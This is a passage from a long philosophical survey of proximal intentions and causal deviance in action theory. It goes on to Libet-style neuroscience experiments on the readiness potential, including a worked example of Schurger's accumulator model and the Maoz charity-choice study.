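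This argument weakens Searle's view more than Mele's. If "distal" and "proximal" describe when someone means to act, the same intention can be distal in the morning and proximal at noon, much as the same woman can be a student and then a graduate. Mele could accept this and keep nearly everything else, because Brozzo still needs intentions that trigger and sustain actions. Brozzo also leaves open how an intention becomes able to start an action. Asarnow, for example, was still in bed even though he had kept his intention and knew that the time had come.

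### Whether every intentional action needs a proximal intention

The examples so far involve people who plainly intend something, but people may not have a proximal intention every time they act intentionally. Michael Bratman distinguished two views. On the Simple View, a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do that very thing. The weaker Single Phenomenon View requires only that the person had some relevant intention. In Gilbert Harman's example, a sniper fires at the enemy, knowing that the shot will reveal his presence. Harman held that the sniper reveals his presence intentionally without intending to. If he is right, the Simple View is false, but the weaker view could still be true because the sniper did intend to fire. Mele rejects the Simple View, which Adams had defended. The dispute about proximal intentions is over whether even the weaker view is too strong.

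In 2001, Ann Bumpus argued that intentions are tied to planning and to working out the means to an end. Her example of a genuine proximal intention, which Mele and colleagues quote, concerns Max, who intends to watch *The X-Files* on Sunday. His intention lasts until Sunday night and then gives rise to an intention to turn on the television now. Spontaneous actions have no such history, and Bumpus holds that people can perform them intentionally without any relevant intention.

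Marcela Herdova's main example comes from some well-known laboratory experiments on the will, in which the subject repeatedly flexes a wrist whenever she feels like it, or presses whichever of two buttons she likes. Herdova argued in 2016 that whatever comes just before each movement shares too few functions with standard proximal intentions to be one. This is compatible with the Single Phenomenon View, since the subject does intend to follow the experimenter's instructions. In 2018 Herdova extended the argument to spontaneous actions outside the laboratory, and suggested that some intentional actions are not caused by intentions.

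Mele replied in 2019 that Bumpus and Herdova both set an unusually high standard for having an intention. He argued that whether every intentional action involves a proximal intention is partly a question for neuroscience. Routine actions favour his view. A man arrives at his office, unlocks the door and turns on his computer, as he does most mornings. He does not deliberate about any of this, but it would be strange to deny that he intends to turn on the computer when he presses the switch.

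Herdova (2024) answered in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed* that intentions, including proximal ones, have functions besides triggering actions, and that other states can trigger at least some kinds of intentional action. So a state that triggers an intentional action is not necessarily a proximal intention.

Part of this dispute seems to be about what to call an intention. Suppose that an urge makes the subject's wrist flex, keeps the movement going, adjusts it to match what she had in mind and then stops it. Mele would have good reason to call the urge a proximal intention, because it would be playing the whole executive role. Herdova could reasonably disagree, because the urge has not ended any deliberation and does not constrain the subject's other plans. The factual question is whether anything that plays this executive role lasts throughout a spontaneous action, or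 whether one event starts the movement and habit controls the rest of it. A wrist flex is a poor test of this because it ends so quickly.

*Illusions of intentionality* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) describes someone who has ground beans and made coffee first thing every morning for so long that walking into the kitchen, half awake, is enough to start the routine. If anyone asks, he explains that he wanted coffee and knew he had to grind the beans first. The paper argues that this explanation is false and that he had no such goal, conscious or unconscious. We could test this by hiding the grinder. If he goes next door to borrow one, he presumably has the goal of making coffee by then, though a sceptic could say that he acquired it only when the habit was interrupted.

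### What people say about simple actions

Mele and colleagues asked whether people without philosophical training attribute proximal intentions to those who act with little or no thought. George Botterill had doubted that everyday psychology has any clear place for such intentions. In the first of two online studies, 197 people in the United States read short stories about simple actions. The researchers reported results for eight stories, each with one event they expected people to call intentional and one they did not. In one story, Carlos takes part in a neuroscience experiment and presses whichever button he feels like pressing, which also produces a brain wave he knows nothing about. Participants rated two statements about each event, that the person intended to do it and that he did it intentionally, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

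Mele and colleagues worried that "intended" might not make people think of an intention for that very moment, so the 231 people in the second study read that the person "had an intention to do that right then". The story about Ivan didn't use this wording because he shouts at once, which already made the timing clear. The mean ratings for some of the events were as follows.

| Event | Study 1: intended | Study 1: intentionally | Study 2: had an intention | Study 2: intentionally |
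|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos presses the orange button | 6.27 | 6.28 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Debby presses a key when she feels like it | 6.35 | 6.45 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
| Greg uses his turn signal out of habit | 6.07 | 5.97 | 5.62 | 5.60 |
| Ivan shouts at a skateboarder who nearly hits him | 5.55 | 5.98 | 5.60 | 5.79 |
| Greg drives over a plastic bag he has noticed | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.18 | 4.33 |
| Carlos produces the brain wave | 2.08 | 2.18 | 2.85 | 2.91 |

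For every story, the average ratings for intending and for acting intentionally fell on the same side of the midpoint. Depending on the story, only 1 to 6 per cent of responses in the first study, and 1 to 5 per cent in the second, rated an event as intentional but not intended, or the reverse. Even the plastic bag, which people disagreed about, got nearly the same rating on both questions.

These results count against Botterill's view, and against Bumpus's to the extent that she is describing the ordinary concept of intention. The results may exaggerate how closely people connect the two ideas, because every participant answered both questions about every story and could have noticed a pattern and stuck to it. A referee raised this problem and also pointed out that the stories about Carlos and Debby do not fully convey how spontaneously participants in the real experiments are meant to act.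 Mele and colleagues suggest giving each participant only one or two stories in future studies.

The ratings cannot settle whether Carlos had a proximal intention when he pressed the button. Mele and colleagues accept this, and allow that Herdova may be right about the laboratory cases, though not for the reasons she gave. The man with the coffee grinder would no doubt agree that he intended to grind the beans, and so would most people watching him, but they would all be mistaken if the sceptical account of his habit is correct.

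## Cases that test whether sustaining is enough

Searle and Mele both exclude the nervous climber by requiring that his intention sustain the movement of his hand. This requirement might be too weak, because an intention could sustain a movement that isn't intentional. It might also be too strong, because some intentional actions may end before any intention can sustain them.

### A tremor that lasts as long as the intention

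Mele's nervous philosopher knocks over his glass too quickly for his intention to sustain anything. Suppose instead that he intends to distract the commentator by rattling a cup on its saucer for as long as she speaks. The intention upsets him so much that his hand starts to shake and rattles the cup. Because he still intends to rattle it, he stays upset and his hand keeps shaking. When the commentator sits down, he gives up the intention and calms down, and the rattling stops.

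His intention has started, sustained and ended the very movement he intended, but he has not rattled the cup intentionally, so an intention's sustaining a movement is not enough to make the action intentional.

If the philosopher's nerves took over before he began trying to rattle the cup, Searle can exclude the case as he does the climber's. If they took over just afterwards, whether he can exclude it depends on how we read continuous efficacy. The content of the philosopher's intention keeps having an effect, since the thought of rattling the cup upsets him. But it does not affect how his hand shakes, so Searle can exclude the case if he requires the content to shape the movement as well as sustain it. Mele can exclude it because the proximal intention sustains the shaking but does not guide the hand.

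The usual repair is to require that a movement be sensitive to the content of the intention. The philosopher's movement fails this requirement, as the climber's did, because his hand would have trembled the same way if he had meant to tap the cup three times, slowly.

This seems right, but sensitivity comes in degrees. A plan to rattle the cup loudly might upset him more and make his hand shake harder, so the loudness, but not the rhythm, would depend on his intention. If his nervousness somehow reproduced every detail of whatever he intended, it would function like an ordinary motor system, and there would be little reason to deny that he was rattling the cup.

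Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, instead requires reliable matching. The person must do about as well as he normally would in similar circumstances, through a causal route that usually leads to that result. This excludes a lucky tremor. A man who always trembles at the right speed might meet the requirement, unless the circumstances vary enough to include heavier cups and quieter rattles.

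Carlos Moya, criticizing Thalberg, proposed a different addition, that the person must be conscious of fulfilling his intention. Schroeder (2017), in *Reasons and First-Person Authority*, agrees, and counts this against causal theories because the awareness belongs to the action rather than preceding it as a cause. But the philosopher can hear the cup and may know that he is getting what he intended. He lacks an awareness of *doing* it, and we can't explain that awareness without first saying how doing something differs from having it happen.

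### Movements too fast to correct

A girl playing marbles flicks one with her finger. The flick is ballistic, meaning it is over too soon for her to correct. If she changed her mind after her finger started moving, it would still hit the marble. Her intention does not sustain the flick, yet she flicks the marble intentionally.

Such limits also affect parts of longer actions. In *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, Pacherie (2006) argues that a proximal intention can control only the aspects of an action that unfold no faster than conscious thought. A tennis player, for example, has very little time to decide how to return a serve. In *La dynamique des intentions*, Pacherie (2003) cites a pointing experiment in which people could not help following a target that had jumped, even though its change of colour was their signal to stop.

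Searle can accept the flick as an intentional action if continuous efficacy requires only an unbroken causal chain, but not if Pacherie is right that he wanted the intention to monitor the movement to the end. Mele can say that the agent's proximal intention triggered the right mechanisms and had nothing left to sustain or guide. But his account excluded the nervous philosopher by requiring guidance, so without that requirement he needs another way to distinguish a flick from a nervous twitch that happens to hit the marble.

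Sensitivity provides one, since it doesn't require any correction. If the girl had meant to flick the marble gently, her finger would have moved more gently from the start, whereas a twitch would have been the same whatever she meant to do.

It seems better to concede that very brief actions don't need sustaining, and to require it only while there is still time for a change of mind to make a difference. Her intention does sustain the game, of which each flick is a small part, but she also makes each flick intentionally. Comparing her to Frankfurt's coasting driver doesn't save the requirement, because he could step in at any moment and she can't.

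### A second person in the chain

A patient intends to raise her arm. A neurophysiologist reads this intention from her brain and decides to carry it out. He stimulates the nerves leading to her muscles, and her arm goes up exactly as she intended. Christopher Peacocke described a case like this in 1979 and denied that the patient raises her arm intentionally.

The movement is sensitive to her intention, because if she had intended to wave, the neurophysiologist would have made her wave. If he also keeps reading her brain and lowers the arm if she changes her mind, her intention sustains the movement and determines its details throughout.

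Searle excludes this case with the same stipulation he used for the man with the rigged arm, that no other agent may intervene. Mele could say that the patient's intention doesn't trigger her own actional mechanisms, since the current goes straight to her nerves. But the neurophysiologist could put his electrode in the motor areas of her brain instead, and it would be odd if moving the electrode made raising her arm her own action.

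Peacocke's repair required that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions, because he thought people must originate their own actions. John Bishop answered with a second case, in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect some of a patient's nerves. He does this intentionally, and her arm would not move without him, but she is surely the one who raises it. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, notes that Myles Brand thought every chain through a second agent destroys the first person's agency. That is hard to believe in Bishop's case, because the assistant does no more than a healthy nerve would.

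Bishop located the difference in control. Even if the neurophysiologist's policy is always to match the patient's intentions, it is up to him how her body moves, so her control over it is at best indirect. To make this precise, Bishop turned to feedback, the information about a movement that a person uses to regulate it. On his account, a person performs a basic intentional action if and only if:

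- she has a basic intention to do it;
- this intention causes the appropriate behaviour through a mechanism that is sensitive to the intention's content; and
- if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to her own central mental processes if it returns to anyone's.

The assistant's wires leave the patient's feedback intact, whereas the neurophysiologist receives the information about the arm himself and makes any corrections. The final "if" allows for the girl's flick, which involves no correction, and for William James's patient with the anaesthetised arm. He could have raised the arm in the dark without feeling it move if nobody had held it down.

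*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* gives two reasons why this doesn't work. First, the neurophysiologist could relay signals in both directions, passing everything he learns about the arm back to the patient's brain. She would then satisfy Bishop's conditions, though he would still decide whether and how to move her arm. Second, feedback can be misleading. Someone could use mirrors and fake images to show a person what looks like her own hand, and she might use these images to steer her real hand into the right position by accident. Her brain would be receiving feedback, but not from the movement she was making. Bishop could require the information to come from the movement itself, but he would then have to say what makes information come from its source in the right way, which raises the problem of deviance again.

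Replacing the neurophysiologist with a machine does not obviously help. Buckareff imagines a fail-safe device that a surgeon has programmed to execute a person's intentions whenever they fit the surgeon's own. He thinks the person still does not act, because the device carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. But a prosthetic hand also has a designer, and its wearer still opens it at will. The surgeon's device also selects among the person's intentions, but that doesn't seem to be what matters. Bishop's assistant could resolve to drop the wires whenever he disapproved of a movement, and the patient would still seem to raise her own arm as long as he held on. The neurophysiologist seems to differ because he produces the movement himself, by his own decision, and neither sensitivity nor feedback captures that difference.

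### Pacherie's three levels of intention

Pacherie responds to deviance by arguing that theories with only two kinds of intention leave a gap between the intention and the muscles, where a fit of nerves can intervene, so her model adds a third kind.

A woman decides to go to the hairdresser at two on Thursday. Her distal intention specifies the action in general terms and leaves open how she will get there. On Thursday, her proximal intention ties this plan to what she can see, so she intends to catch this bus and push open that door. Through it, she also keeps track of her progress and of side effects. If she were driving and running late, she might give up on being punctual if arriving on time meant speeding through crowded streets.

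Her *motor intention* specifies how her arm and hand move as she pushes the door. It involves a *motor representation*, a state of the motor system that specifies a movement in detail and helps control it, usually automatically and too fast for conscious thought. Motor representations also occur when people watch someone else act or imagine acting themselves. Pacherie calls them motor intentions only when their role is to produce the movement.

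Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) stress in *Intentions* that all three kinds of intention operate during the action. As the woman travels, her distal intention still keeps the trip in line with her reasons for making it, her proximal intention guides how she deals with the bus and the door, and her motor intentions control her limbs.

In 2003 Pacherie proposed that an event is an action if and only if a motor intention causes, guides and controls it. The climber has no motor intention to open his hand. In an example from L. H. Davis, a lover intends to kneel and propose but is so overcome with emotion that his legs give way, and he has no motor intention to make that movement either. The same explanation applies to the rattling cup. Pacherie's proposal also fits the flick, because a motor intention can set the force of the girl's finger even though her proximal intention has no time to adjust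 it.

An action that we can explain by the person's reasons also requires a proximal intention that turns into the motor intention. Pacherie describes a smoker who is absorbed in a problem and reaches for her cigarettes without noticing. A motor intention controls her hand, so she is acting. If she then notices and decides to carry on, a proximal intention also starts to control the action. This offers a middle position on the man who makes his coffee half asleep, which is that he is acting, but perhaps without any intention of the kind that reasons explain.

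Brozzo objected in 2017 that motor intentions are not intentions. People can't consciously access them in full, and they don't combine freely with beliefs and desires, so nothing directly keeps them consistent with the rest of what a person thinks. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept much of this description but reply that proximal intentions constrain motor intentions from above, and that monitoring at all three levels normally detects any conflict. Whether these constraints hold matters more than whether motor intentions should be called "intentions".

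In their 2019 paper, Mylopoulos and Pacherie also revise the account of motor representations. Pacherie's earlier work relied on David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's theory that one visual system supports conscious perception while another guides movement and is largely closed off from what a person knows. This fitted poorly with Pacherie's claim that the way someone grasps a cup depends on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down. Mylopoulos and Pacherie cite later evidence that the two systems exchange information. They also divide the movement system into a fast part that processes an object's current shape and position, and a more stable part that stores how to use familiar objects. Knowledge of what a cup is for can therefore influence the grip.

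### Deviance below the motor intention

Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, argues that adding motor representations moves the problem of causal deviance without solving it. In Chen's version of the marriage proposal case, John intends to kneel, but stress gives him cramps that lower him smoothly to one knee. His motor representation of kneeling is normal, and he doesn't notice the cramps. He has the right intention and motor representation, and makes the right movement, but he has not knelt intentionally. Similarly, a golfer called Jun is so anxious that his muscles tense and relax in exactly the pattern of his usual swing.

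To support the idea that cramps could be so graceful, Chen points to dystonia, a disorder in which involuntary contractions can resemble well-practised movements. In a third case, Jane intends to raise her hand, but a spasm from an unrelated neurological condition raises it first. This case is less useful because, if her intention plays no part in causing the spasm, it is a coincidence rather than a deviant causal chain.

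The cases of John and Jun show that having the right motor representation is not enough. But Pacherie requires the motor intention to *cause, guide and control* the movement, and John's does none of these while the cramps lower him. A case that challenges her account needs a motor intention that causes the movement. The climber with the damaged nerve is such a case if his motor system sends a command to open the fingers slowly and the nerve turns it into a spasm.

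Searle's requirement of continuous efficacy already excludes the spasm. Mele has to rely on guidance again, since the proximal intention did trigger the right mechanisms. Pacherie can say that the motor intention caused the opening without controlling it. All three answers depend on whether the movement is sensitive to the command, and it isn't, since a different command would have produced the same spasm.

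This repair may have to be repeated at every step down to the muscle, but the number of steps is limited. Below the motor command there are only nerves and muscle fibres, and if they pass on the details of the command, nothing else seems to be missing.

The connection between the motor intention and the intention above it causes more difficulty. If the climber's horror sets off a practised movement for dropping a rope, and a motor intention controls his fingers, then by Pacherie's definition he is acting, like the smoker. But whether he is carrying out his decision to let go depends on how that decision is connected to the motor intention. Chen makes the related point that a motor representation runs in the same way whether the person's intention produced it properly or by accident.

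### How an intention reaches the motor system

An intention to pick up a cup has a content that a sentence can express, and it is made of concepts that also occur in the person's beliefs. A motor representation has a different format, suited to controlling muscles. Yet when people act, the two usually specify the same outcome, and the match is not a coincidence. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia call the problem of explaining this match the interface problem.

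Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that the intention points to the motor representation. Someone can point to a line on a map and say "follow that route" without describing the route. In the same way, the content of an intention might be "do that", where "that" refers to whatever outcome the motor representation specifies. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the speaker must already know which line to point to, and that the proposal doesn't explain how an intention picks out the right motor representation.

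Their own solution relies on learning. A spectator of figure skating may know what a triple salchow is, but only someone who can perform the jump has what they call an executable concept of it. Using this concept in a proximal intention activates a *motor schema*, a stored outline of the movement with some values left open. Perception and attention help to fill in these values, which for a reach include the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow. Critics reply that the same problem arises between the concept and the schema, because they still differ in format.

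Shepherd proposes that some intentions have both kinds of content. He bases this on experiments showing that where people mean to aim affects how their motor systems adapt. Mylopoulos and Pacherie think close coordination between two separate states could explain the same results. Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani instead propose that intentions and motor representations share a motor format. Chen cites Wayne Christensen's objection that this proposal tacitly brings back the translation it was meant to avoid.

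The solution based on learning seems the most promising, though it is incomplete. Two states can be reliably connected without sharing a format, much as a pianist's fingers can follow printed notes. If practice has connected many different intentions with the movements that carry them out, a change in the intention will produce a suitable change in the movement.

The intention need not settle every detail of the movement. Someone who means to pick up a cup has usually not chosen a grip or wrist angle. Mylopoulos and Pacherie therefore favour the view that an intention *biases* the motor system towards a range of suitable movements, while perception and context settle which one occurs. Wayne Wu explains the bias through attention. The intention directs her attention to the cup and not the jug beside it, and what she sees of the cup then helps guide her hand.

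Chen hopes this idea will avoid the problem of deviance altogether, because an intention that biases a movement does not strictly cause it. But biasing is a way of causing, just as weighting a die affects how it lands without determining every throw. John's intention could also direct his attention to the right patch of floor while the cramps brought him down on it.

### What a sustaining state must do

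The four conditions below do not guarantee that a movement is an intentional action, because Peacocke's patient may meet all of them. They describe what a state must do to sustain an action that lasts long enough for someone to change or correct it.

1. The state must be present during the act. An intention that fixes every command at the start and then vanishes has only launched the movement.
2. It must make a difference to the act, so that removing or changing the state partway through would stop or change what happens. John's motor representation is present as he sinks to his knee, but it makes no difference.
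3. It must make this difference because of its content. The philosopher's intention keeps the cup rattling, but an intention to tap it slowly would have produced the same tremor.
4. It must respond to departures from the plan. If the cup slips, the hand should adjust in whatever way brings the movement closer to what the person intended, using information from the movement itself.

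## Experiments on when a human intention begins

A state can't sustain an action unless it is present during the action, so one way to look for intentions in the brain is to ask when they begin. Neuroscientists have studied this question for over forty years, mostly with very small movements and mostly because of an argument about free will. Their experiments also bear on the dispute between Mele and Herdova over movements people make on a whim.

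### Libet's clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested six college students, though one student's brain recordings were too poor to be of much use. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, she could flex her right wrist or fingers whenever she felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers also told her not to plan when to move, but to let the urge appear on its own.

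After each movement, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Libet called the reported time *W*. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when her muscles became active, and others on her scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain that precedes voluntary movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered it in 1965. Libet could not measure it for a single movement, so he aligned 40 recordings at the moment the muscles became active and averaged them.

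On average, W came about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. When a student said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential typically began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, or about 350 milliseconds before W. When a student remembered planning some of the movements, it began more than a second before the muscle activity.

Libet tried to measure the error in these reports. He gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked them to date those too. They placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting W by that amount makes the gap slightly wider. In a separate series of trials, they reported when they had actually moved, and on average they chose a time 85 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Libet suggested that they were aware of the brain's outgoing command and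 not of the moving hand.

Libet concluded that the brain decides to start a movement, or at least to prepare to start it, before the person is aware of any decision. He thought consciousness could still initiate actions that follow deliberation, which he had not studied, and could veto a spontaneous movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it began. The students reported that they had sometimes felt an urge, suppressed it and waited for another.

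### Mele's reply

The recordings show that brain activity precedes reported awareness. This means the brain has already decided by then only if that activity is a decision or a proximal intention, and Mele has argued since 1997 that Libet gave no good reason to think it is. Mele published a chapter in 2007 with the subtitle "Why Libet Has Not Shown What He Says He Has".

Mele's main point depends on his distinction between wanting to do something and having settled on doing it. Libet described W to his students as the time of an urge, an intention, a decision or a wanting, as if these were the same, and the students usually chose "wanting" or "urge". The brain activity that begins 550 milliseconds before a movement might be only an urge, or an early stage of preparation that makes an urge likely. The proximal intention could come later, perhaps at about the time people report.

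Mele supports this with experiments in which people move as soon as they notice a signal. They presumably acquire the intention to move *now* when they notice it, and their muscles respond in well under half a second. So a proximal intention doesn't need 550 milliseconds to produce a movement. (It is possible that a signal finds people more fully prepared than Libet's students were, in which case the two times are not comparable.)

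He also uses one of Libet's later experiments against him. Libet asked people to get ready to flex at an agreed clock time but to veto the movement at the last moment. A build-up resembling the readiness potential appeared anyway. Since they had agreed from the start not to flex, they can hardly have intended to flex at that time, so the build-up must have been something other than an intention to flex.

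Finally, Libet's students had a distal intention before any recording began. When they accepted the instructions, they consciously decided to flex a wrist at some point in each trial. *The performance of mind* (2026) similarly argues that only the awareness of exactly when the movement will start lags behind the brain activity. This seems right, and it makes Libet's result much narrower, since the students had already decided whether to move and roughly how. But that earlier decision does not show that they consciously chose the moment, which was the choice Libet was trying to time.

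### How random activity can produce a ramp

Mele argued that the early activity could be something other than a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, gave a precise account of what else it could be.

When people decide what they are looking at in poor light, a common theory is that their brains add up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A person who may move at any time has no evidence to add up. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism anyway and feeds it with its own random activity. The instruction to move raises the activity of the motor system to somewhere near the threshold, and the movement starts when a random fluctuation happens to carry it across. In each short step of time, the level of activity *x* changes by

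Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step in seconds. *I* is a constant push towards moving, included because participants don't want to stay in the laboratory all day. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* down more strongly the higher *x* is. The last term is noise, a random number ξ drawn from a bell curve around zero and scaled by *c*. Schurger and colleagues set *c* at 0.1 and chose the other values to match how long people waited before moving, which gave *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

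Without noise, *x* would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. The example run below adds noise, starting from 0.22. Its random draws are invented, and its steps last half a second instead of the model's thousandth of a second to keep the arithmetic short.

| Time (s) | Random draw ξ | Push minus leak | Noise | New level x |
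|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.000 | −0.042 | 0.178 |
| 1.0 | +0.9 | +0.011 | +0.064 | 0.252 |
| 1.5 | −1.1 | −0.008 | −0.078 | 0.166 |
| 2.0 | +0.4 | +0.013 | +0.028 | 0.208 |
| 2.5 | +0.7 | +0.003 | +0.049 | 0.260 |
| 3.0 | +0.8 | −0.010 | +0.057 | 0.307 |

The level crosses the threshold in the last step, after climbing steadily for a second and a half. Nothing special happened at 1.5 seconds, when this climb began, to mark it as the moment the brain began to move the hand. The level had climbed just as steeply between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds and then fallen back, and it would have fallen back again with a different draw at 2.5 seconds.

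Averaging produces this illusion consistently. Researchers align their recordings at the moment of movement, so they average only stretches of activity that ended in a threshold crossing. Because each level of activity depends heavily on the one before it, activity just before a crossing must already have been fairly high, and activity a little earlier somewhat high. This connection fades further back in time, so the average starts at its usual level and rises in a smooth ramp. Similarly, if someone recorded the height of the sea only in the seconds before a wave reached their shoes, the recordings would always show the water rising.

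Schurger and colleagues ran Libet's task with 16 people, 14 of whom had usable brain recordings. They kept the model values they had taken from the waiting times, lined up the model's runs at the threshold crossings, and averaged the output leading up to them. This average closely matched the measured readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the button press (r² = 0.96).

Libet anticipated this kind of explanation. He argued in 1983 that some consistent bias would still have to enter the random process when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still be initiating the act at that point. In the accumulator model, however, the push towards moving is constant throughout the trial, and the ramp appears without any new bias entering the process.

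In the model, activity is always fluctuating, so it should sometimes be close to the threshold even when the person has no thought of moving just then. This led to a new prediction that people should respond faster to a sudden signal to move at those moments. Schurger and colleagues interrupted 13 people with clicks at random times and told them to press at once. Compared with the slowest third of responses, the fastest third followed a slow build-up that had begun well before the click. The fast responses came no later in the trials than the slow ones, so a general readiness that grew as people waited does not explain the difference.

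This is fairly strong evidence that a build-up can occur without a decision behind it. It is weaker evidence that the readiness potential consists only of random fluctuation, and Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that this is possible. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had participants wait for something to appear on a screen. In some trials they could skip ahead when they chose, and in others they skipped when told to. Brain activity varied less and less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the decrease was more marked when people had chosen the moment themselves. An accumulator model could reproduce this pattern only if its noise was assumed to decrease before a self-initiated action, so the process may be more orderly than a constant level of noise. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between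 the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, changed the model differently, replacing noise that is independent from step to step with noise that carries over, as noise in real brains does.

On the accumulator account, the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, which Schurger and colleagues place about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Their participants reported an urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, on average. If the account is correct, people notice their decisions at about the time they make them, and there is no gap of the kind Libet described between decision and awareness, because the decision does not happen at the start of the ramp.

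This account doesn't make the movement unintentional. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee in reach. She put the cup there in order to drink from it, and will reach for it sooner or later. A random fluctuation may explain why she reaches now rather than half a second later, but it is no accident that she reaches for the coffee. The model fits two descriptions of this case. Mele could say that her distal intention prepared for the action and that her proximal intention begins at the threshold crossing. Herdova could say that the crossing is only a trigger, since it settles only the timing of her reach.

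### Recordings from single neurons

Scalp electrodes pick up the summed activity of many cells. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) used electrodes inside the brain to record 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons. Doctors had implanted the electrodes in 12 people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures began. These patients performed Libet's task during the recordings and reported W at 193 milliseconds before the key press, on average.

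Of the 760 units in the medial frontal cortex, a region that helps plan and initiate movement, 128 either sped up or slowed their firing in the last 400 milliseconds before W. In the temporal lobe only 20 of 259 units did so, about as many as chance would produce. Fried and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish activity before W from activity at least a second and a half earlier. Using 256 units from the supplementary motor area, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time 700 milliseconds before W, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These units were pooled from several patients, so the figure does not measure accuracy for any single person.

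The classifier only had to sort segments of recordings that all ended in a movement. It did not have to detect upcoming movements in continuous activity, which would have meant ignoring every rise that no movement followed. The result therefore does not establish that an observer could know what a person will do before she knows it herself, although people often interpret it that way. Schurger and colleagues argue that their model would produce the same kind of predictability, since neural activity that fluctuates towards a threshold looks different shortly before crossing it than it did earlier.

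Another of Fried's findings is harder to explain by fluctuations in timing alone. Three further patients could choose which hand to use as well as when to move, and the activity of 83 units predicted the hand well above chance. The early activity therefore carried information about what the person was going to do. We would expect this if the activity were an intention, but also if it were an urge to use a particular hand, or two random processes, one for each hand, racing towards a threshold.

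### The veto and the point of no return

Researchers can try to stop a person after this early activity begins to test whether it commits her to moving. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues turned Libet's veto into a game. *Do We Have Free Will?*, from Neuroscience News, reproduces the results from their *PNAS* paper. Players earned points by pressing a button while competing against a computer trained to detect their readiness potentials as they occurred. When the computer detected one, it gave a signal to stop.

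The players could often cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the signal came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. The researchers called this limit the point of no return. The result refutes the idea that a readiness potential, once under way, inevitably leads to a movement. We would expect this result if the build-up comes before the decision, but someone who thinks the brain decides early can say that it then reversed its decision.

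The 200-millisecond limit partly measures how quickly people respond to signals, because a player has to notice the signal and react to it. It does not measure how late a person could stop of her own accord. The game also does not show that a veto is conscious from the start, as Libet hoped, because a veto might itself begin unconsciously.

Ariel Furstenberg has argued that a cancelled movement can involve a proximal intention, even if the person was never aware of the intention and never acted on it. He combines Mele's view that people can have proximal intentions unconsciously with O'Shaughnessy's idea that a person can be trying or striving before anything visible happens. He uses these ideas to interpret recordings in which the brain seems to begin preparing one action and then the person does another. In his view, the first intention was real, but a veto or a rival action overcame it.

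This is not a contradiction, because a proximal intention can fail, as when Asarnow intended to get up and stayed in bed. But he could tell us what he intended, whereas the recording is the only evidence for an unconscious and unexecuted intention. In the run in the table, activity rose to 0.252 at one second and fell back without the person having settled on anything. To count a similar rise in a real brain as an abandoned intention, we would need evidence that it was more than a fluctuation, such as a connection with one particular action. Evidence that the rise favoured the left hand over the right would help, though an urge could also favour one hand.

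### Choices that matter

Flexing a wrist for no reason may be a poor guide to how people decide about things they care about. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary and deliberate decisions in the same 18 people. In each trial, a participant saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In deliberate trials, her choice decided which charity would receive $1,000, while in arbitrary trials each charity would receive $500 whichever key she pressed.

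People took 2.33 seconds on average to make a deliberate choice and 0.99 seconds to make an arbitrary one. Their deliberate choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, while their arbitrary choices agreed 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but none that differed significantly from zero before deliberate ones. They used Bayes factors to test whether it was entirely absent before deliberate choices. A Bayes factor below 1 favours the absence of an effect, and one below about a third counts as moderate evidence for that absence. Their original analysis gave inconclusive values of 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones. When they instead measured the activity against a baseline just before the movement, they got 0.332. It is safer to say that the readiness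 potential was much weaker before deliberate choices than that it was missing. Activity sloped significantly towards a movement in 14 of the 18 participants for arbitrary choices and in 5 for deliberate ones.

The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, to check whether slower responses might have blurred the signal. A later signal, which reflects the motor cortex preparing one hand and not the other, was the same in both conditions, so only the earlier build-up depended on the kind of choice. Maoz and colleagues explain this by extending the accumulator model. In their model, a process driven mostly by noise settles arbitrary choices, while a process in a different part of the brain settles deliberate ones by comparing the value of the options.

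If the readiness potential were the mark of an unconscious decision to act, it should have appeared before both kinds of choice. Its absence before deliberate choices counts heavily against generalising from Libet's task to choices such as whom to marry. It does not show that deliberate decisions begin consciously. The only sign that a participant had decided was her key press, so the experiment had no measure of W, and the process of weighing the charities could have reached its result before she was aware of it.

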